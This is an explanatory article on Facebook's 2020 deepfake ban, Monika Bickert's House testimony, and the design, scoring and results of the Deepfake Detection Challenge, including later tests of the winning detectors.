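# Monika Bickert, Facebook's 2020 Deepfake Ban and the Deepfake Detection Challenge

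## What did Bickert say about the deepfake ban and about detection?

In January 2020, Monika Bickert was vice president for global policy management at Facebook (now Meta), where she led work on content policy and counterterrorism. She had previously been the company's lead security counsel and had spent eleven years as a federal prosecutor. On 6 January she announced that Facebook was banning a class of misleading videos made with artificial intelligence, and two days later she defended the ban before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Her written statement, *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020), also described the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest that Facebook and its partners had set up to find software that could recognise such videos.

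A deepfake is a video altered or made with deep learning, a kind of machine learning that trains large neural networks on many examples. Definitions varied at the time. Thorbecke (2020), in *Facebook's ban on deepfakes a 'baby step' but won't eliminate disinformation*, also counted altered audio, while the contest's organisers meant only face swaps, in which a neural network replaces one person's face with another's. A cheapfake is a misleading video made with ordinary editing, such as slowing or cutting, and no machine learning.

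The altered video that had caused Facebook the most trouble was a cheapfake. In May 2019, someone slowed a clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that she seemed drunk. It drew millions of views in 48 hours, according to the transcript of a June hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). Facebook left it up despite complaints. Fortune (2020) noted that the clip was technically not a deepfake because its maker had not used AI.

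### The ban

News of the ban came out late on Monday 6 January, first in the Washington Post and then, as Owen (2020) reported for Harvard's Nieman Foundation, from Facebook itself. Bickert set out the terms in a company blog post called "Enforcing Against Manipulated Media", and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reprints much of it. Facebook would remove a video only if it met both of these conditions:

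- Someone had edited or synthesised it, beyond improving its clarity or quality, so that an average person would not notice the change and would probably come away believing that a person in the video had said words they never said.
- It was the product of AI or machine learning that "merges, replaces or superimposes content onto a video" and makes the result look authentic.

The ban was narrow because a video had to meet both criteria. A flawless fake edited by hand could stay up because it involved no machine learning. An AI-made video of a person doing something they had never done could also stay up, as long as it didn't make them appear to say something they hadn't said. When Jan Schakowsky, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, asked about this at the hearing, Bickert confirmed that the rule did not cover videos in which only the image had changed (transcript in House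 Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Americans at Risk*, 2021). The ban therefore did not cover a face swap with no speech, even though the contest's definition of a deepfake did.

Bickert also exempted parody, satire, and videos edited only to omit or reorder words. The exemption for cutting is large, since omitting part of a sentence can reverse its meaning. The week before, a clip cut from genuine footage had made Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, appear to voice white nationalist views. The Hill's *Lawmakers voice skepticism over Facebook's deepfake ban* pointed out that Facebook would not remove that clip or the Pelosi one under the new rule.

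A video exempt from the ban still had to obey the rest of Facebook's Community Standards, its published rules on what it removes. These covered nudity, graphic violence, voter suppression and hate speech in any photo, video or recording, whether or not AI had made it. Bickert told Congress that Facebook would also remove manipulated media spread by coordinated networks of fake accounts. The nudity rule probably mattered more than the ban did. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, wrote in *Facebook Announces Deepfakes Ban* (2020) that 96 percent of online deepfakes put women's faces into pornography without their consent. If that figure is roughly right, Facebook could already remove nearly all the deepfakes then in circulation, and the new rule dealt with a small but politically important remainder.

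Outside organisations in Facebook's fact-checking programme could still rate posts that the removal rules did not cover. Bickert said the programme had more than 50 partners working in over 40 languages, all certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. When a partner rated a photo or video false or partly false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and refused to run it as an advertisement. Facebook also put a warning screen over anything rated false and notified people who tried to share it or had already shared it. Pages and web domains that kept publishing such material lost reach and, after repeated offences, the ability to advertise or earn money. Bickert defended leaving false videos up by saying that the label gave people information and context.

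Fact-checkers could choose what to rate, but machine-learning models also ranked posts for them, using signals such as user reports and comments that expressed disbelief. She wrote that algorithms "cannot fundamentally tell what content is true or false". With hundreds of millions of items posted every week, ranking was a sensible way to allocate the limited time of a few dozen organisations. It was also inherently slow, because it relied on signals such as disbelieving comments, which people write only after watching a video.

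### The written testimony

Bickert told the subcommittee that deepfakes were "still relatively rare on the internet", though she gave no count, and that they posed a significant challenge as their use increased. She wrote that the policy was "designed to prohibit the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people".

With that aim, the ban targeted the fakes that Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, had least expected to catch. When the company announced the contest in September 2019, four months before the ban, Schroepfer compared the work to the fight against spam email and told MIT Technology Review that Facebook might not catch the most sophisticated fakes. "We'll catch the obvious ones," he said. He added that the company was not yet using any detection methods because the forgeries were improving so quickly.

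Bickert's testimony had a separate section on detection, mostly about the contest. She said researchers in universities, government and industry "still lack strong data sets" for studying deepfakes and comparing ways of finding them. Facebook had therefore built a new set of training videos, using an outside vendor to recruit a varied group of consenting participants, and was paying for research collaborations and prizes. The partners she named included Cornell Tech, the University of California, Berkeley, MIT, Microsoft, the BBC, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. The goal was "to produce technology that everyone can use" to detect videos altered with AI to mislead people.

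The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups, oversaw the contest through its new Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity. Facebook had a seat on that committee, so it was helping to supervise a contest it was also funding, alongside people from outside the industry.

Most of this repeated Facebook's (2019) announcement of the contest the previous September, which stated the goal in almost the same words and made the same complaint about the lack of data. By January Bickert could name some further partners, such as the BBC and WITNESS, but she could not yet tell Congress how well anyone's detection software worked.

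Bickert wrote that Facebook was "dedicating significant resources" to the effort but gave no figure. Firstpost's report on the ban put the contest's funding at $10 million. Facebook's earlier post opening the contest, *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site*, gave the sum as more than $10 million in awards and grants, plus up to $1 million in computing credit from AWS.

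Bickert never claimed in her testimony that Facebook had a working deepfake detector. She came closest when she said generally that the company learned of rule-breaking posts through "proactive technical measures or reports". Such a ban can operate for a while on reports alone, because staff can examine a single notorious video by hand, but finding videos that nobody has reported takes software.

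### The hearing

Bickert was ill at the hearing on 8 January and told the members that she would keep her remarks short and rely on her written statement. She left the Deepfake Detection Challenge out of the shorter spoken version, perhaps only to save her voice, but she also did not mention it in any of her answers during the hearing, which ran for about two and a half hours.

The argument about the ban was much more about the Pelosi video than about detection. In her opening statement, Schakowsky called the policy "wholly inadequate" because it would have done nothing about that clip. She then asked Bickert for a yes or no on whether the policy would cover it. "It would not fall under that policy," Bickert replied, adding that Facebook's other rules on misinformation still applied. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, asked why the company had not taken the video down. Bickert answered that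 Facebook preferred to help people assess material that was already part of public debate. She said the clip had been labeled false, but Facebook could have got it to fact-checkers faster and made the label clearer. Facebook's newer label hid the image until the viewer clicked through. BNN Bloomberg (2020) had reported the day before that Facebook accepted it had moved too slowly.

Schakowsky's objection was sound, and it was not about technology. Facebook knew the clip was doctored and chose to keep it up, so even a perfect deepfake detector would not have led Facebook to remove it.

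Another witness, Joan Donovan, who led research on online manipulation at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, raised the question of how Facebook would find the videos it had just banned. She regarded cheapfakes as the wider threat, and Schakowsky asked her whether there was any reason to treat cheapfakes and deepfakes differently. Donovan said she understood why the deepfake policy was narrow, but that there was "no consistent detection mechanism for even finding deepfakes at this point". She said she would like to know how the platforms planned to look for them, whether on upload or in some other way. Schakowsky, who was short of time, interrupted her and turned to another witness.

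Bickert came closest to answering a few minutes later, when Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that human eyes could not keep up with Facebook's traffic and asked how the company used AI against deepfakes and other violations. Bickert said that Facebook used both people and technology to assess whether media had been manipulated, but she did not describe the technology. Her example came from the fact-checking programme, where software detects comments from friends calling a post a hoax and sends the post to a fact-checker, which is useful but does not involve analysing the video.

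Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican, asked how Facebook would decide whether a video was misleading. Bickert told him that a fundamental part of the decision would be whether AI or deep learning had changed or fabricated the video in a way that the average person would not notice. Bucshon then asked who the average person is, and she said these were "exactly the questions" that Facebook had been discussing with more than 50 experts. Her answer made removal depend on establishing that AI had been used, and in January 2020 the company was still running a contest to find out how well software could do that.

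Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked how long Facebook took, on average, to flag a suspicious post, get it reviewed and act on the result. Bickert said that it depended. She said that the effect was instant if a fact-checker rated something unprompted, and that fact-checkers were often very quick to rate material Facebook flagged to them. McNerney asked whether this was fast enough to keep a deepfake from going viral, and she gave no figure. He also asked for an independent audit of the company's work against disinformation by 1 June. Bickert replied that Facebook was happy to follow up on specific suggestions. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the social media business, said that the fact-checking services were "massively understaffed" and received far more material than they could handle.

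Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat who had introduced a bill requiring labels on deepfakes, was the only person in the room to bring up the contest. She noted that Facebook was a founding member and said detection was only partly a technical matter, since someone also had to define a fake and decide which fakes were acceptable. She asked how Facebook would separate Hollywood's deepfakes from malicious ones. Bickert replied that the ban matched what many academics would call a deepfake, and that Facebook hoped to agree on common terms with the rest of the industry. She did not discuss the contest or say how Facebook would tell the two kinds apart.

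Clarke then asked whether the test should be the maker's intent or the subject matter. Bickert said that intent is often difficult to tell, so the definition depended on the effect a video would have on the viewer. This matches the wording of the ban. She had been less careful earlier in the hearing, when she agreed with Frank Pallone, the chair of the full committee, who described the banned videos as "intended to mislead." Clarke was right on the main point. A detector estimates how likely a video is to be a deepfake, and even with a perfect one, Facebook's staff would still have to judge whether an average person would believe the words or recognize the joke.

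Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, was friendlier to the ban than most of his colleagues. But Biometric Update reported that he wanted to see whether Facebook could detect deepfakes at the speed and scale required, and that he promised to monitor cheapfakes too.

Nobody could have told him when Bickert testified in January, because the entrants were still building their models. The contest had opened only the month before and, as Forensic Magazine's *Facebook Announces Steps to Take on Deepfakes* noted, ran until 31 March. The results came out in June, and the best entry correctly classified 65.18 percent of videos it had not been trained on.

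## How was the Deepfake Detection Challenge built and scored?

The contest grew out of a meeting in spring 2019. Schroepfer later recalled on Facebook's technology site that he was talking with the company's AI Red Team, whose job is to think like attackers. People who made deepfakes were drawing on published AI research, but researchers spent little time on detection. A contest would give researchers a stronger reason to work on it.

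### Partners, money and oversight

Facebook announced the challenge on 5 September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and academics from six universities: Cornell Tech, MIT, Oxford, Berkeley, Maryland and Albany. Facebook (2019) reported on 21 October that advisers from the Technical University of Munich and the University of Naples Federico II had also joined. AWS joined as technical partner at the same time.

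Facebook paid for nearly all of the challenge. Fortune (2019) reported that the company's initial $10 million was to cover setting up the contest and a database of fake videos, as well as grants and prizes. The prizes came to $1 million, so most of the money went elsewhere. AWS offered each entrant at least $1,000 in computing credit, and up to $10,000 for entries that showed promise. Facebook planned to enter its own team but take no prize money.

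The Partnership on AI said in September that its steering committee would oversee the contest independently, including by setting the rules and scoring participants. *On AI & Media Integrity* (Leibowicz, 2019), a December post for the Partnership, described a role that sounded smaller, in which the committee guided governance and helped to shape the scoring, the leaderboard, the entry requirements and the terms of access to the finished models. Its members came from three technology companies (Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon), three news organisations (the New York Times, the BBC and Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada) and three non-profit groups (WITNESS, XPRIZE and First Draft). All three technology companies were backing the contest, so "independently" was an overstatement.

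In *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs*, WITNESS, one of the outside members, asked for tools that people outside the United States and Europe could get and use, and for detectors whose reasoning a journalist could explain to a sceptical audience. It also wanted detectors to work on the partial fakes and compressed copies that circulate on social networks. The contest partly addressed this last demand, because Facebook degraded many of the test clips. It did little to make detectors' reasoning easier to explain, because entries only had to produce a probability for each video.

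Deciding who should have access to the detectors was harder. Publishing a detector helps fact-checkers, but it also lets deepfake makers test their work against it until they evade detection. Under the rules, anyone could enter without sharing a model, but a team that wanted a prize had to open-source its work.

### How Facebook made the fakes

Facebook needed footage of people who had agreed to let it alter their faces, which many earlier datasets lacked. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company filmed 3,426 paid actors and collected 48,190 videos, which averaged a little over a minute and totalled about 38 days of footage. The actors wore no special make-up and were filmed without professional lighting, because the victim of a deepfake might well be a private person filmed at home. They stood in bedrooms, hallways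 and backyards and talked about subjects such as the perils of junk food, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Launches Its Deepfake Detection Challenge*.

Only 960 of the actors appear in the finished dataset, because time and computing power ran short. Most of the fakes came from a method that needs a separate model for every pair of faces, and each model took about a day to train on one graphics processor (GPU). The first 857 people chosen for training could have formed more than 360,000 pairs, and training a model for every pair would have taken one GPU almost 1,000 years. Facebook instead paired people who looked alike, which also gave better swaps, and trained 6,683 models on more than 800 GPUs.

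That method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes an image down to a compact code and then rebuilds the image from the code. The half that does the squeezing is the encoder and the half that rebuilds is the decoder. To put Ben's face on a video of Anna, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Software finds the face in every frame of both people's videos, crops it, and lines it up by the eyes and nose.
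2. One encoder trains on both faces, but each person has a separate decoder. Anna's decoder learns to rebuild Anna and Ben's learns to rebuild Ben. Because the encoder has to serve both, it comes to capture what the two have in common, such as pose and lighting, and leaves the features peculiar to each person to the decoders.
3. For the swap, a frame of Anna goes through the shared encoder and then through Ben's decoder. Out comes Ben's face, turned and lit as Anna's was.
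4. Software pastes the new face into the original frame, blends it along the edges, and joins the frames and the sound back into a video.

Many off-the-shelf face-swapping programs replace the face only up to the eyebrows, which can leave a person with two pairs of eyebrows, so Facebook's version also covered the forehead. It blended only a thin border because blending the whole face tended to produce an average of the two people. Facebook also sharpened a random selection of the fakes, which took little computation and made them look much better.

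Dolhansky and colleagues chose the autoencoder for most of the clips because most public deepfakes came from software of this kind, such as the free program DeepFaceLab. They added four other methods:

- A "morphable mask" warps one person's face to fit the position of another's features. It looks passable in a still frame and obviously wrong in motion.
- Neural Talking Heads animates a person's likeness from a handful of pictures.
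- FSGAN swaps faces without needing a new model for each pair, and copes well with extreme head positions.
- A modified StyleGAN, an image generator, gave the worst results, with eyes that drifted in different directions.

The last three use generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The morphable mask uses no machine learning, so its videos did not meet the organisers' definition of a deepfake, but they still counted them as deepfakes in the contest.

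Facebook also altered the voices in some clips, using software that converts one speaker's voice into another's. It chose those clips without regard to whether it had swapped the face, and a false voice did not make a clip count as a deepfake in the contest. This rule fit oddly with a ban on videos that made people appear to say things they hadn't said. It could also mislead entrants, because the contest's tagline, which Albumentations' *Deepfake Detection Challenge* reproduces, was "Identify videos with facial or voice manipulations". An entrant who flagged a genuine face with a false voice would have lost points.

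### From the preview to the black box

Researchers first saw the data in a preview on 21 October 2019. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) describes 5,244 clips, with 66 actors and two unnamed face-swapping methods. The preview skewed toward women, at roughly 74 percent, and white people, at roughly 68 percent. By the launch, Facebook reported a balance of 54 percent women and 46 percent men.

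The contest opened on 11 December on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, and closed on 31 March 2020. Facebook ran the entries against the black box test set in April and May, and announced the results on 12 June. The clips in all three main sets lasted ten seconds, and no actor appeared in more than one set.

| | Training set | Public test set | Black box test set |
|---|---|---|---|
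| Clips | 119,154 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of deepfakes | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Source | Facebook's actors | Facebook's actors | Half Facebook's actors, half internet videos |
| Number of actors | 486 | 214 | 260, plus the people in the internet videos |
| Face-swap methods | Autoencoder, morphable mask, Neural Talking Heads, FSGAN | The same, plus StyleGAN | The same as in training, plus whatever the makers of the internet deepfakes used |
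| Clips with added disturbances | None | About 79% | About 79%, including new kinds |

The training set held 100,000 deepfakes and only 19,154 genuine clips. A model trained on that mixture without correction could learn to label nearly everything fake and do badly on a test where half the clips were genuine. Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz write in *DeepFake Detection Challenge* that their team at IQT Labs dealt with this by keeping only one randomly chosen fake of each genuine clip.

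Facebook left the training clips unaltered but changed most of the test clips. Some changes mimicked the damage that videos pick up online, such as blur, noise, a lower resolution or a different frame rate. In about 30 percent of clips, text, shapes or other people's faces moved across the picture. The black box test set had further changes that entrants could not practise on, including greyscale conversion and the dog-mask and flower-crown filters popular on social media. Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the company also included make-up tutorials, paintings and other material likely to confuse a detector.

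YouTube channels that specialise in deepfakes often put a logo on their videos, and a model trained on those videos might learn to recognise the logo instead of the swap. To detect this, Facebook included such logos among the disturbances but put them only on genuine clips, which a model relying on logos would wrongly classify as fake.

The internet videos were the more important novelty. Facebook wanted to know whether detectors would work on deepfakes made with unfamiliar methods, but the half of the black box test set that it made itself contained no new face-swap method. StyleGAN, the one method missing from the training data, appeared only in the public test set. The black box set could therefore test unfamiliar methods only through the internet videos, and nobody had recorded how those deepfakes were made. Dolhansky and colleagues released only the half of the test data made from Facebook's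 own footage, so later researchers could not rerun the more realistic part of the test.

### Scoring

Entries had to give the probability that each clip was a deepfake. Kaggle scored these answers by log loss. If *p* is the probability given, the loss is −ln(*p*) for a deepfake and −ln(1 − *p*) for a genuine clip, where ln is the natural logarithm. The final score is the average loss over all the clips, and lower is better.

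If a clip is a deepfake, a detector that gives it a 0.9 probability of being fake receives a penalty of 0.105, and one that gives it 0.5 receives 0.693. A detector that gives it 0.01, rating it almost certainly genuine, receives 4.6, about 44 times the first penalty.

Those large penalties can outweigh many correct predictions. If a detector gives eight out of ten deepfakes a 0.9 probability of being fake and the other two 0.01, it classifies eight correctly, but its average log loss is about 1.01. A program that answers 0.5 for every video, without analyzing any of them, scores 0.693, which is better. The contest therefore rewarded detectors that gave probabilities closer to 0.5 when they were more likely to be wrong, and a ranking by log loss need not match a ranking by the share of videos classified correctly.

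In the preview paper, the organisers had proposed a different measure, a weighted form of precision that counts each false alarm many times over because genuine videos vastly outnumber deepfakes on a real platform. Dolhansky and colleagues dropped it for the ranking because the figures were very small and rather noisy, and they only needed to put the entrants in order. That is a fair reason for a contest, but it means the winning score by itself is a poor guide to how a detector would perform on Facebook's traffic.

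### Keeping the test honest

Entrants submitted code, and the organisers ran it on videos that the entrants could not see. This prevented teams from watching the test clips and entering their own judgements, or tuning a model to those clips. It also let the organisers limit computing time. Each entry had 90 hours on a single GPU to process the 10,000 black box clips, or about 32 seconds a clip, and most needed only about four seconds.

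A team that submits many models and keeps the one with the best score will slowly fit its model to the 4,000 clips behind the leaderboard, even without seeing them. Teams had many chances to do this, since 2,114 of them submitted 35,109 models, or nearly 17 each on average. To address this problem, the organizers gave no feedback on the black box test set while the contest was open and allowed each team only two entries for it.

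Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent 'Deepfake Detection Challenge' Winner* (2020) quotes the contest's rule on outside data, which let teams train on other material if it was free to every participant and they posted it on the contest forum before the entry deadline. Several entrants complained that the rule was unclear. Selim Seferbekov, who later won, asked how the organisers would check compliance, and his question about using YouTube videos went unanswered for three months. The two leading teams later lost their places because of the dispute.

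### The Partnership on AI's report

The Partnership published its report on the challenge on 12 March 2020, less than three weeks before entries closed, so its advice was for whoever ran the next contest. Leibowicz (2020) introduced the report's six insights in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*. The main argument was that journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups needed much better access to detection tools, but that these tools had to be kept from people trying to evade detection.

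The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) explains the recommendations in more detail. Detectors should sort material for human reviewers and supplement journalists' existing checks, because finding that AI made a video does not show whether it is harmful, and detectors would miss cheapfakes like the Pelosi clip. Organisers should consult outsiders early enough to influence the dataset and repeat such contests often, since methods change within months. Some of the prize money should go towards easy-to-use tools, and entries should have to make their results understandable to non-specialists, for instance by drawing a box around the part of the picture that looks manipulated.

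The report recommended scoring rules that discourage gaming and account for generated videos being much rarer than authentic ones. The challenge did well at discouraging gaming, but it did not try to account for this rarity, and deepfakes made up half of each test set.

To address the problem of access, the report also suggested giving trusted organisations a detector's code at once and everyone else six to twelve months later, so that defenders had a head start. Facebook's rules had no such delay, but the company took up the related idea of attacking the detectors before publishing them. After the contest, teams from Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich tried to fool the winning models and found ways to make them miss deepfakes and flag genuine videos.

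## How accurate were the best detectors?

Facebook announced the results on 12 June 2020. The best model on the public test set scored 82.56 percent. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18 percent on the black box test set, and Facebook reported that none of the 2,114 teams reached 70 percent there. Facebook's own researchers also entered, but their final model had run-time problems in the last evaluation and did not appear on the leaderboard.

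Seferbekov, a computer vision engineer at the mapping company Mapbox, had stood fourth on the public leaderboard. The other prizewinners had stood lower, one of them as low as 37th. Dolhansky and colleagues give the log loss of the five winners on the whole black box test set and on each half of it:

| Final place | Team | Place on public leaderboard | Log loss, all clips | Log loss, contest's own clips | Log loss, internet videos |
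|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| 2 | WM | 37 | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3 | NTechLab | 6 | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4 | Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5 | The Medics | 17 | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

The changes in rank were less dramatic than they look. Less than 0.01 separated first place from fifth, and the tenth team finished at 0.451, so a small change in score could move a team several places. Nearly everyone did worse on the new videos. In *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*, Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias report that their entry worsened from 0.44 to 0.56 but lost only one place. About 40 percent of the final entries scored worse than 0.69, roughly the score of a program that answers 0.5 every time.

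Two teams had finished above Seferbekov in the preliminary standings, but Facebook moved both down for using outside data that it said the rules did not allow. According to Synced, the leading team, All Faces Are Real, had built a set of faces from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public image collection, and from YouTube videos under a licence that permits commercial use. Facebook asked the team for permission from the people shown, which the team could not get because it could not identify them. The team argued that it had followed the rule on outside data, and that Facebook was relying on a different rule about the paperwork winners had to supply.

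All Faces Are Real ended up seventh, with a log loss of 0.4453. That score would not have put the team first, so it presumably belongs to the team's other entry, as each team was allowed two. The most accurate detector may therefore not have won the contest.

### What the 65.18 percent measured

Most people took 65.18 percent to be the share of videos that the winner classified correctly. Facebook's account of the results calls the figure "accuracy", and Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* read it that way in June 2020, while complaining that the results were hard to interpret. But Synced, two days after the announcement, and Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) both gave it as "average precision", which is a different measure. The paper by Dolhansky and colleagues does not show how the figure was calculated.

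The winner's average log loss on the contest's own clips was 0.198, which limits how many it can have misjudged. If a detector calls a video a deepfake whenever it gives a probability above 0.5, each wrong call adds at least 0.693 to its total loss. The winner was therefore wrong on at most 29 percent of those clips (0.198 ÷ 0.693) and right on at least 71 percent. If 65.18 percent was its accuracy over two equal halves, the contest's clips and the internet videos, its accuracy on the internet videos was at most 59 percent.

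That would be a poor result but a possible one. However, 71 percent is only a minimum, and the true figure was much higher. Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay, in *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*, reran the five winning models on the 5,000 contest clips that Facebook released. Seferbekov's first-place model classified 92.68 percent correctly, and the other four scored between 90.86 and 93.90 percent. For its overall accuracy to be 65.18 percent, Seferbekov's model would have to have been right on only 37.7 percent of the internet videos. That is far worse than tossing a coin, and very hard to believe of a model that did better than chance at ranking those same videos.

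Facebook's headline figure was probably the winning log loss turned into a percentage, not the share of videos classified correctly. The winner's log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct answers. This matches the headline figure to four digits, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Average precision does not fit well either, because the best models scored higher than 0.65 on the internet videos alone, and the other half of the test was much easier.

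Dolhansky and colleagues report the winner's precision on internet videos at three settings. When it was strict enough to catch only 10 percent of the deepfakes, 98 percent of the videos it flagged were deepfakes. Precision was 76 percent at a middle setting and 54 percent when it caught 90 percent of the deepfakes. If half of the internet videos were deepfakes, the middle setting classified between 60 and 67 percent of the videos correctly. (This is a range because the paper gives the recall at that setting as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another.) Averaging this accuracy with 92.68 percent gives an overall accuracy of about 76 to 80 percent at a well-chosen threshold. So the winner was probably better than its famous score suggests, but most of its success came on videos made by the people running the contest.

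### Contest clips and internet videos

On internet videos, the winner's log loss was 0.661, barely better than the 0.693 from answering 0.5 every time. NTechLab had the best score of the five on the contest's own clips but did worse than 0.693 on internet videos. The order of the five nearly reverses between the two halves. Seferbekov and The Medics had the highest losses on the contest clips and the lowest on the internet videos.

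Dolhansky and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models did generalise. The best of them reached an average precision of 0.753 and a ROC-AUC of 0.734 on internet videos alone. Both measures look only at how a detector ranks videos, from most to least suspicious:

- ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen deepfake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.
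- Average precision comes from working down the ranked list, noting the precision each time another deepfake turns up, and averaging those values. Guessing gives roughly the share of deepfakes in the set, here about 0.5, and a perfect detector again gives 1.

A ROC-AUC of 0.734 means that the detector ranked a random fake video as more likely to be fake than a random real one almost three times out of four. That is well above chance, but a detector can achieve it and still have a very poor log loss, because log loss also penalizes misplaced confidence. A model that has seen only Facebook's deepfakes may give a new kind of deepfake a 0.02 probability of being fake. The models had learned something that carried over to internet videos, but the probabilities they gave for those videos were close to worthless.

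The paper's other argument, that the dataset is good for training real-world detectors, is weaker. Dolhansky and colleagues base it on the finding that, across all the submissions, models that did well on the contest's clips tended to do well on internet videos. But many submissions were no better than random, so this correlation partly shows that working models outperformed broken ones, and it disappears among the five best.

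Nobody established exactly why the internet videos were so much harder. Biometric Update repeated Fortune's guess that Facebook's fakes differed in subtle ways from those in circulation. This is plausible, since the winners had trained on Facebook's fakes, and the contest's own test clips were made by the same process.

### How the winning models worked

All five winners detected faces in a video's frames, cropped them, and passed them to image-recognition neural networks. Seferbekov's model took 32 frames from each clip, ran the faces through seven copies of EfficientNet-B7, a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, and averaged the results. According to Facebook, every winner used some version of EfficientNet, and most combined several networks. The Medics and NTechLab also used networks that process consecutive frames together, which can detect flicker or jerky movement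 that doesn't show in a single frame.

Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias thought the winners owed their success more to how they varied their training data than to their choice of network. Seferbekov blanked out parts of faces during training so that the model could not rely on one giveaway feature, such as a badly drawn mouth. WM used a second network to find the parts of the face that most influenced the decision, then cropped to them or removed them. NTechLab blended each fake frame with the genuine frame it came from, in varying proportions.

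None of the winners used the videos' sound. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias did, and it improved their score, but they finished well behind the winners. The top models also didn't use traditional forensic techniques, such as checking for the noise pattern that a particular camera sensor leaves in its images. Facebook could not tell whether these techniques didn't help or the entrants hadn't tried them.

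Of the disturbances that Facebook added to the test clips, visual noise and other people's faces drifting across the picture were among the hardest for detectors to handle. Blurring, rotation and mirror-image flips were easy, probably because entrants routinely apply them in training. Oddly, the flower-crown filter, which covers only part of the forehead, hurt detection more than the dog mask, which covers the nose and mouth.

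### Later tests of the winners

Trabelsi and colleagues also tested the five models on 2,000 videos from an older research collection, half of them fakes made by a method the models had not trained on. The accuracy of Seferbekov's model fell to 75.24 percent and NTechLab's to 70.60 percent, while Eighteen Years Old scored 92.04 percent. The researchers suspected that something was biasing that last result and left the model out of their next experiment. Combining the other four raised accuracy on these videos to about 84 percent at best. The models made partly different mistakes, so a platform would do better to run several of them than to use only the challenge winner.

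*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) compared the winning model with 15,016 people in two online experiments. In the first, participants saw a deepfake next to the genuine video it came from and chose which was fake. Of the 882 participants who judged at least ten pairs, 82 percent "outperformed" the model. This result deserves little weight, because choosing between two versions is easier than judging one. The pairs also came from the contest's training set, and Groh and colleagues did not score the model on them. They instead compared the participants with Facebook's 65 percent figure, which was probably not a measure of accuracy.

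Their second experiment was much fairer. People watched clips one at a time from a set of 50 contest clips that the model had not trained on, and said how confident they were that each was a deepfake. Participants recruited through a paid research panel were right 66 percent of the time, and the model was right on 80 percent of the clips. Only 13 percent of the recruits beat it. Of the ten clips the model failed on, it answered 50–50 on seven and was wrong on three, which agrees well with the error rate that Trabelsi and colleagues found.

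Averaging many people's answers closed the gap. The recruits' average answer was right on 76 percent of the clips, and the average answer of volunteers who had seen at least ten videos was right on 86 percent. When recruits could revise their answers after seeing the model's, their accuracy rose from 66 to 73 percent.

Groh and colleagues also included deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un, which the model gave an 8 percent and a 2 percent probability of being fake. The researchers suggest that the model failed because it had learned to spot face swaps, but these videos altered the lips to match new speech. People could also consider whether Kim would be speaking English. Seeing the model's answer reduced the share of people who recognised the Kim deepfake from 56 to 34 percent. Two videos are a tiny sample, but both were the kind of video that Bickert's ban described.

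Facebook's researchers checked whether the winning models worked equally well for everyone. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) matched 4,945 of the contest's test clips to the actors' self-reported age and gender, and to a skin type that trained annotators assigned on a six-point scale. Seferbekov's model had a log loss of 0.147 for the lightest skin type and 0.265 for the darkest. All five winners did worse on the darkest type than on the lightest, although the scores did not worsen steadily from one type to the next. Differences by age and gender were smaller.

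The mistakes on genuine videos are more worrying because they amount to false accusations. All five models classified the same 38 genuine clips as fake. Half of those clips showed people with the two darkest skin types, who made up about a third of the actors in the full collection.

Unlike the successful attacks by Facebook's academic partners, these tests all used videos that nobody had designed to defeat the winning models in particular.

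### Detection since then

Detectors have improved a great deal on research datasets since 2020, but much less on the videos that people encounter. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-source video detectors on 45 hours of video that social media users and users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged as possibly manipulated during 2024. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 on the datasets in their original papers, but from 0.50 to 0.63 on these videos. The best of the three had originally been tested on several datasets, including the one from Facebook's contest.

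The best commercial video detector reached 78 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.79. An open-source model that Chandra and colleagues retrained on part of the new collection reached 75 percent, which suggests that the companies' main advantage is fresher training data. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would score at least 90 percent, but they infer this from how often their own labellers agreed with one another. The videos were harder than average because people tended to submit ones they could not judge themselves, but those are the cases for which someone would want a detector.

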